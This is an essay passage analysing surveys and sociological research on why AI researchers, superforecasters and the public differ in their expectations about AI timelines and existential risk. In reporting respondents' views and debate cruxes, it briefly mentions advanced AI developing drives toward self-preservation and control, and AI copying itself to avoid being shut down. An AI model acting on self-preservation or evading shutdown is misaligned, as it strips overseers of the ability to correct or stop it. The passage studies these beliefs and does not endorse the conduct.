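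AI Impacts also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found that people working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. But the best evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5 per cent figure is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI.

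Some people, like Dietterich, did not respond because they rejected the premise. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts suggests that they might make up a tenth of non-respondents. Suppose that is right, that all of them would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The refusers would then be 8.5 per cent of everyone invited, and the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is still 5 per cent.

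AI Impacts therefore has the better case on sampling. The London team reports no comparable check and acknowledges that people who chose to answer may differ from those who did not. The team's criticism of the questions is stronger. AI Impacts' own results support it, because an estimate doubles when the wording changes, and a good sample doesn't correct for the effect of wording.

A later survey had a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP. One question offered three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to how the question was framed. After criticism, the institute also corrected its description of the result. *Introducing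 LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of the panel will say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. The original version presented this as a 23 per cent probability of the rapid scenario. That is a different claim, because an expert could be certain that 23 per cent of colleagues will choose "rapid" and that they will be wrong.

### Country, career and employer

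In the AI Impacts survey, the background factor most clearly linked to timelines is where respondents took their first degree. Grace and colleagues found that people who took theirs in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also gave extinction a median probability of 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for people educated in Europe or North America, and gave extremely good outcomes a higher probability. They seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

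People educated in Asia made up about 39 per cent of those whose region was known. Leaving them out would push the field's overall date back by roughly four years (0.39 × 11). It therefore helps to check where respondents studied when comparing expert surveys from different decades or conferences. The survey doesn't show why region matters, but culture, age, specialism and access to different news are all possible explanations.

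Neither years in the field nor number of citations significantly affected respondents' timelines, although each comparison split about 200 people into four groups, too few to reliably detect a difference of several years. More experienced respondents were slightly less worried about the dangers. Of all respondents, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of those with ten or more years in their field and 48 per cent of those with twenty or more. If the field's youth affects its views, it probably makes them slightly more pessimistic.

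People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 5 per cent among people who had thought about it little. They also gave a higher median chance of extremely good outcomes, 15 per cent compared with 10. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may have thought about the subject more because they were already worried, so this doesn't show that more thought leads to a higher estimate of extinction risk.

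Employers matter less than the common picture of reckless companies and cautious professors suggests. Company researchers in the London survey were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, but also more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 per cent against 7) as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5 per cent.

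In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, participants predicted when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median member of the public 2037, and the median superforecaster 2028. The experts' earlier date than the public's is hard to attribute to enthusiasm for AI, because superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy, named an even earlier one. The public may have known less about recent progress.

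### Tool or agent?

A person's belief about one aspect of AI often predicts their other beliefs better than their job or sex does. In the London survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 per cent of believers named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of non-believers, while 10 per cent of non-believers named hype, compared with 2 per cent of believers. Believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though these were not necessarily the same people who worried most about existential risk or alignment.

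Field (2025) surveyed beliefs about AI risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field looked for pairs of statements whose ratings tended to go together.

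Two sets of views emerged. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group generally wants AGI sooner than the second.

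Those who held the tool view also knew less about safety research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but the causation could run the other way, since people who find a subject silly rarely read up on it.

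Respondents' views overlap too much to form two opposing camps. Field drew a link between two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 on a scale from –1 to 1. At 0.25, one answer can account for about 6 per cent (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably think that the danger is real but that other people exaggerate it.

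The sharpest contrast in the survey is between safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Safety researchers were also the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. However, they made up only 9 per cent of the sample, about ten people at most, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. It's also almost true by definition that people who work on preventing catastrophe don't consider the risk overstated.

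### What temperament adds

These findings concern researchers' countries, jobs and beliefs, which are not personality traits, so they don't show that personality shapes expectations. The AE Studio survey is the exception, because it recorded both the temperament of alignment researchers and their views on alignment. AE Studio used a random forest to predict the views from the temperament scores, and its predictions were better than chance. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

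That is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose half of 125 people hold a certain view. Coin-toss guesses will be right about 50 per cent of the time, but chance will often move the score by four or five points, and occasionally by nine. If researchers try to predict ten unrelated views and count as a success any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, they have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false success. And if 70 per cent of people hold the view, a program that ignores temperament and always guesses "yes" will be right 70 per cent of the time, so predictions should be compared with 70 per cent rather than 50.

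Even if personality scores predict people's views on AI, temperament might have little to do with it. Neuroticism varies with age and sex, so personality scores partly indicate who is young or female. If younger researchers prefer different kinds of alignment work, the scores could predict those preferences even if personality doesn't affect them. Researchers can check this by predicting views from age and sex first, then measuring how much personality scores improve the predictions, preferably in a new group of people.

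Predictions can also beat chance when the link is very weak. If half of a group holds a view, and the program predicts that view for half of the group, 60 per cent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2.

Research on philosophers suggests we should expect only weak links between people's traits and backgrounds and their views on AI. Like AI forecasters, philosophers argue about abstract questions where evidence rarely proves anyone wrong, so temperament could easily influence their answers. In *The Psychology of Philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) gave 314 professional philosophers a questionnaire on 30 central disputes, along with measures of personality, well-being and life experience. They found little or no sign that personality or demographics predicted philosophical views, but some narrower characteristics did. For example, philosophers with more interest in numbers were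 more likely to be physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, and those who had had a transformative experience were more likely to believe in God.

In a sample of that size, a correlation has to be roughly 0.2 or larger to remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many links at once. The study could therefore have missed somewhat smaller effects of personality, but it would almost certainly have detected correlations of 0.3 or more.

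If the correlation between a trait and AI timelines were as strong as 0.2, and forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 years, a person who scored one standard deviation above average on the trait would expect AI about three years earlier than an average person. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the difference would be six years. In the AI Impacts survey, asking for a probability instead of a date changed the answer by 17 years.

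## Were they selected for their views, or did the work teach them?

Temperament is only weakly linked to expectations, so much of the gap between insiders and outsiders may have other explanations. The main ones are that people held the field's views before they joined it (selection), that the work taught them things outsiders don't know (knowledge), that they absorbed the views of colleagues and friends (social influence), and that they came to believe what it pays them to believe (financial interest).

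All four explanations can apply to one person. A student who expects AGI soon takes a job at an AI company, sees how fast its models improve, eats lunch every day with people who expect AGI by 2030, and owns shares that will be worth more if they are right. To separate the explanations, we have to look at the moments when they predict different things.

| Explanation | When people enter | When they learn more | When they argue with outsiders | When they leave |
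|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | They already hold the field's views | Little change | Little change | They keep their views |
| Knowledge | They think like other people | They move towards the field's views | The gap narrows as evidence spreads | They keep their views, which slowly go out of date |
| Social influence | They think like other people | Little change unless their peers move | Little change | They drift towards their new peers |
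| Financial interest | Their views shift with the job | Little change | Little change, especially in public | Their views shift once they have no stake |

Real careers are less clear-cut than the table. People who leave a field have often already stopped believing in it, so the change of mind may have caused the departure. Someone who leaves an AI company may keep their shares and so still have a financial interest in its success. A person who reads only one side of a dispute may also learn many true things and still make a bad forecast.

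### How economists studied themselves

Economists have faced a similar question about their own students. Experiments suggested that economics students behave more selfishly than other students, either because economics attracts selfish people or because studying it might make them selfish. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected about 60 per cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent. Among the other students, those nearer graduation defected less, but there was hardly any such decline among economics majors.

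That comparison still used different students at different stages, so Frank, Gilovich and Regan also asked the same students at the start and end of a term how honest they would be, for example if they found an envelope containing $100. A larger share of students gave more cynical answers at the end of term in a microeconomics class taught by a game theorist than in an astronomy class. A second microeconomics class, taught by a specialist in economic development, fell in between.

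Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) replied in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that what students say about honesty may differ from what they do. They left addressed envelopes containing $10 in cash in classrooms, and people returned 56 per cent of those left in economics classes and 31 per cent of the others. Frey and Meier (2003) had better data for *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* Every term, students at the University of Zurich decide whether to pay into two funds that help other students. Records of these decisions showed that studying economics did not make students less generous, and that selection could explain why economists behaved differently.

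The Zurich study could separate selection from training because it had records of the same people's real choices from the start of their studies. Nobody seems to have comparable records for AI. The large surveys reach people only after they have joined the field, and usually only once. Training programmes could collect better data. MATS, which rejects more than nine in ten applicants, could ask all of its applicants for their timelines when they apply and again a year later. Comparing people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would show how the fellowship itself affects their views.

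### Four months of argument

The closest thing to a test of whether argument changes people's views is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or on nuclear, climate or biological risks. They made forecasts on 59 questions, discussed their forecasts in teams and then revised them.

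*The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the tournament's organisers rewarded participants, given that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Participants could earn money for persuasive arguments, for predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other people would forecast.

The two sides hardly changed each other's views on AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

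The disagreement was not mainly about how good AI would soon be. Alexander quotes the organisers' finding that the groups gave almost the same forecasts for AI's scores on three benchmarks in 2030. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction rose only to 1 per cent, so most of the gap would have remained even if they had accepted the insiders' view on timing.

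Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this result would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing all the evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Comparing forecasters' skill did not settle the dispute either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

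The lack of convergence counts against the knowledge explanation, but only if the participants shared what they knew. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, doubted that they had. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each, which left little time for any one dispute. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

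McCluskey also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think recent advances were hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. This is slight evidence of social influence, though people may also spend time on a forum because its members seem to be right.

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and most did not.

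### What divided the camps

The institute then tried a smaller, more intense debate. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by the wider effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

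This time the question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the debate, saying that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

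Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with those arguments or had not understood them.

They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

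An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows why even a good crux does so little to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent thinks some warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4 per cent, and if not, it falls to 0.4 per cent. The warning matters to the sceptic, since it more than triples the estimate, but the new figure is still far below a worried participant's 25 per cent.

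The camps agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant put the chance at 88 per cent. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. But the sceptics expected change to take much longer. The median worried participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

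Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to general views about the world. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. This group also put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. The sceptics said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system.

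Such broad starting points fit the selection explanation, because people probably bring them to the subject. But the organisers recruited two groups who already disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how either group formed its views. It also gives some support to social influence, because one of the most informative cruxes for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think deference to the group is the less likely reason, since someone who sees trusted people change their minds will usually infer that important new evidence has appeared.

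### Do arguments change newcomers' minds?

Debates between people with settled opinions can fail to reveal what they learned years earlier. Field's survey also included a short experiment, in which the AI experts rated the nine statements again after reading a randomly chosen passage. Three passages warned about advanced technology and were by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a news article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

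Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the news article did. Field takes this as a sign of firm worldviews, but the experiment may just have been too small to detect an effect, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With ratings as varied as these, the averages of two groups that size would often differ by a third of a point on the five-point scale even if the passages had no effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of how years of work in a field might change someone's views.

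A poll at Harvard found more change in people's views. In March 2026, about 180 people attended an event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

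The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. How much a person's estimate changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
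| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 points |

We would expect this if people learn from arguments, because those who have already heard an argument gain little from hearing it again. But a persuasive speech for a false conclusion could produce the same pattern. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody asked them again a month later. Soares, who gave the speech and co-wrote the book, was also studying his own effect on an audience.

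People arrived at the event with an average estimate of 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. That 34-point difference is more than five times the effect of the event, although the researchers answered over two years earlier and were not told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before the event, the attendees who knew most about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew little. In this audience, choosing to attend seems to have mattered more than prior knowledge.

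### What moved the superforecasters

The best evidence for learning comes from people who did not make their careers in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Panellists used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

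| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, the gap between superforecasters and experts halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The most common view among superforecasters shifted from AI as a technology of the decade in 2025 to AI as a technology of the century by 2026. Meanwhile, the gap between experts and the public grew.

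Nobody chose the superforecasters for an interest in AI, and these figures come from the same people over time, so neither selection nor a change in membership easily explains the rise. They were probably responding to what AI systems had done over that period. This fits with the sceptics telling Rosenberg and colleagues that demonstrations would do more than theory to change their minds.

The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does nearly all the economically useful mental work better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 per cent likely. About 70 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive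 effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of the experts and 42 per cent of the public.

Enthusiasm for AI doesn't easily explain these answers, or the panel's dates for eight-hour software tasks. But superforecasters who agree to answer questions about AI every month may be more interested in it than their colleagues, and they may have moved toward the experts partly out of respect for them. The questions were about impact, timing and benefit, so the results don't show that superforecasters have come closer to the experts on extinction.

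### What staff see that the public doesn't

AI companies are well placed to find out whether the work taught people their views, and Anthropic has partly tried. In August 2026 it put mostly the same questions to its staff and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

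*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the research, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The adults came from an online panel that people sign up for, so the sample missed anyone who doesn't use the internet. Adults could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The analysis left out these answers. Staff did not have that option, but they could skip questions.

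Staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the economy. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of staff.

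Anthropic's offices are an unusual place from which to judge AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Most people's experience is very different. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe AI as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory.

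Trying models before their release probably explains less of AI company employees' confidence than outsiders often suspect. If secret models were the main reason for the gap between staff and the public, staff should have said that AI could already do much more than the public believed, unless they were thinking only of released models. Also, someone who sees each model six months before everyone else should reach the public's later conclusions about six months early, which is too small a lead to produce a gap of 52 percentage points over what will happen by 2030.

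Staff may know more than the public about the pace of change. Two people can agree about today's AI and still disagree about 2030 if one of them has closely watched several generations of models improve. Unreleased models would matter a good deal if they showed that progress was speeding up. The public's view may also be catching up with that of staff. When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, Park reports, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

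Selection and social influence could produce the same results, however. People who expected rapid progress had more reason to join Anthropic, and they now work among others who expect it. A breakdown by length of service would help separate these explanations. If employees in their first week already answer like those who have been there for three years, the work has probably done little to shape their expectations for 2030.

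### Does pay shape what people expect?

Anthropic's staff also have money at stake. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November 2026, three months after the staff survey. By the end of the month, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described it as a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect AI to transform the economy, so they have a reason to want forecasts of rapid growth to be right. When Sacher and colleagues fed people's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1 per cent in 2030, compared with 5.4 per cent for the median adult's.

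Critics make the opposite charge against safety researchers, whose salaries depend on donors or employers who think AI is dangerous. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small weakens the case for their own job. On this view, builders have a financial incentive to be optimistic and safety researchers have one to be alarmed, while both have reason to say that powerful AI is coming soon.

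One reply is that people's beliefs about AI may have led them to their financial stake in it. People who expected AI to advance quickly were more willing to work for a young AI company and accept part of their pay in shares, so they would now be richer and more optimistic even if the shares had never affected their judgement. Similarly, some safety researchers chose the work because they were already worried. Many of them could earn more by building AI, so greed doesn't explain their alarm well, although status and job security can influence people too.

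Pay also doesn't predict some of what insiders believe. In AI Impacts' survey, company researchers and academics gave the same median chance of extinction. Anthropic's employees expect AI to take over most of their own work, which may not be a comforting belief for people who depend on their salaries. Superforecasters, who have no special stake in AI companies, expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

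Still, an interest can affect judgement without anyone lying, and it probably affects what people say in public more than what they write in a survey. Nolan reports that Anthropic has fallen out with parts of the safety movement that helped to create it. Wealth may have changed the company's views, but former allies can also agree on the size of a danger and quarrel over what to do about it.

The share offering allows a better test. Once employees are free to sell, Anthropic could repeat the questions it asked in August and see whether those who have sold their shares become less optimistic. It would need each person's earlier answers, because the employees who sell first may be those who already expected the least from AI.

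## How do groups of futurists come to share a picture of the future?

Long before ChatGPT, sociologists were studying how groups come to expect the same future, mostly in fields far from AI. They rarely attribute it to temperament. In their accounts, people share a picture of the future because they compete for the same money, read the same books or are similarly involved with a technology.

### Promises that people have to keep

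The **sociology of expectations** studies how claims about a future technology change what people do now. One of its early case studies, *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998) by Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, is about membranes, thin materials that let some substances through and block others. It describes how separate lines of work, such as removing salt from seawater and cleaning blood, came to count as a single promising field. Researchers promised results to win funding. Once governments and companies had accepted the promises and funded the work, the researchers had to try to deliver the results, and rivals felt they had to join in.

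*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) explains that a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. If this applies to AI, forecasts of rapid progress will cause some of that progress. A company that persuades investors AGI is near can buy more chips and hire more researchers, and so bring AGI nearer. Insiders who predicted an early date for AGI could then turn out to be right even if they had no special insight.

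Warnings can have the same effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and helped the AI company DeepMind find funding.

However, funding speeds up only the kinds of progress that money can buy. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised more than they could deliver. The theory predicts booms and disappointments, but not which will come next or whether the technology will do good.

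### Who is most certain?

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, describes how doubt about the missiles' accuracy was lowest among people at a middle distance from the work. Engineers who built the guidance systems knew how much they were inferring from tests. American test missiles, for example, flew from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but wartime missiles would have flown over the Arctic. Officers and officials who relied on the missiles without building them tended to trust the accuracy figures. People who opposed the missile programme, or preferred bombers, doubted them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident users form a dip, which MacKenzie called the **certainty trough**.

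For AI, this predicts that executives, investors, policy advisers and keen users will be the most confident, and that both the researchers who train the models and the critics who distrust the companies will be less so. Executives and commentators do much of the public talking, so the public would hear a more confident forecast than the researchers would give.

Nobody seems to have tested this properly. Testing it would mean asking each group for a range of dates as well as a best guess, then comparing the widths of the ranges. AI Impacts found that the dates researchers give shift with the wording of the question, but we don't know whether executives' dates would be steadier.

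Safety researchers don't fit the scheme well. Many work closely with the models and distrust the companies that make them, and both should make them doubt that the technology will work. Yet they tend to expect it to become extremely powerful, and doubt instead that anyone will be able to control it. MacKenzie's engineers and bomber enthusiasts were arguing about whether a weapon would hit its target, whereas a person can be almost certain that AI will work and still be very unsure what it will do.

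### National and corporate visions

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea of **sociotechnical imaginaries** in *Containing the Atom* (2009). These are pictures of a desirable future that a society shares, builds into its institutions and acts out in public. Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, where the physics and many of the reactor designs were the same. American leaders promoted peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but saw the state mainly as a regulator that had to contain a dangerous technology. South Korean leaders saw nuclear power as a way to develop the nation.

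On this view, researchers with similar training should expect different things from AI if they grew up with different national visions of technology. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates. Jasanoff and Kim would predict this kind of difference, though it may have other causes.

Barkett applies the idea to companies by comparing two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman's is about a thousand words long and full of confident declarations, while Amodei's is ten times as long and heavily qualified, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer says he is not a prophet but prophesies anyway, presents AGI as the next step in history, acknowledges risks without changing his conclusion, and implies that his company is indispensable without describing it as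 a business.

Altman and Amodei share a vision of the future even though they have very different public personalities and compete for customers. Barkett concludes that this shared vision comes at least partly from their companies' position, and not from either man's personality.

Two essays are limited evidence, and their writers are less independent than the comparison requires. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI until 2020, so the two men spent years in the same conversations. Barkett also acknowledges that no other company is in quite the same position, which leaves nothing to compare the two with. Both men also had to raise enormous sums from investors, which may explain the similarities without any theory of imaginaries. Barkett accepts this as part of the explanation, but argues that such essays also help create the authority their writers rely on.

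### Earlier communities of futurists

After the Second World War, the US Air Force set up RAND, which hired mathematicians, physicists and economists to think about nuclear war. One of the physicists, Herman Kahn, made the scenario a standard tool for thinking about the future. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) set out possible outcomes ranging from two million American deaths and a year of economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a century of recovery. Kahn wanted large civil defence programmes to reduce the deaths and shorten the recovery. Congress never funded anything on that scale, and no nuclear war happened. Kahn left RAND to found the Hudson Institute and made forecasts for the year 2000, which had mixed accuracy.

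Many people at RAND also believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined in his twenties, later recalled that he had not signed up for RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was well ahead. RAND's analysts were very able and came from several disciplines, but they worked for the Air Force and relied on much the same intelligence.

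W. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013) describes two later movements. In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed space colonies as an answer to fears that the Earth was running out of resources. He thought the first, with 10,000 inhabitants, could be ready as early as 1988. Engineers, students and readers of counterculture magazines formed the L5 Society, named after a point in space where a colony could keep a stable position relative to the Earth and the Moon. Their plans depended on NASA's promise that the Space Shuttle would fly cheaply and dozens of times a year. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and nobody built a colony.

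One of O'Neill's young collaborators, Eric Drexler, turned from space to nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that they might destroy life on Earth if they copied themselves uncontrollably. Programmers, engineers and former space enthusiasts gathered around Drexler's Foresight Institute. In 2000 the US government launched a large nanotechnology programme. The promise of such machines had attracted the money, as van Lente and Rip would expect, but most of it went to chemists and materials scientists, who chose the easier goal of making better coatings and electronics. Some of them, most prominently the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible.

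A third circle, the extropians, included some of the founders of AI safety. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and its mailing list drew in programmers, cryptographers, economists and philosophers, among them Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. They looked forward to much longer lives, digital money, minds running on computers and superhuman AI. Nobody has stopped ageing, but digital money now exists, and at least one extropian, Hal Finney, helped to get Bitcoin started.

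Many extropians also expected a singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people would make the future impossible to foresee. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which originally aimed to bring about the singularity. Within a few years he decided that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless people first learned how to give it safe goals. The institute changed its purpose and later became MIRI. Yudkowsky still expected superintelligence to change everything, and had changed his mind only about whether it was likely to be good.

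The extropians did much to build a community around this worry, but they weren't its only source. As Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

### How AI safety passes on its ideas

The most detailed study of that community today is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. An epistemic culture is the habits a group uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism (the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously) have merged into one such culture.

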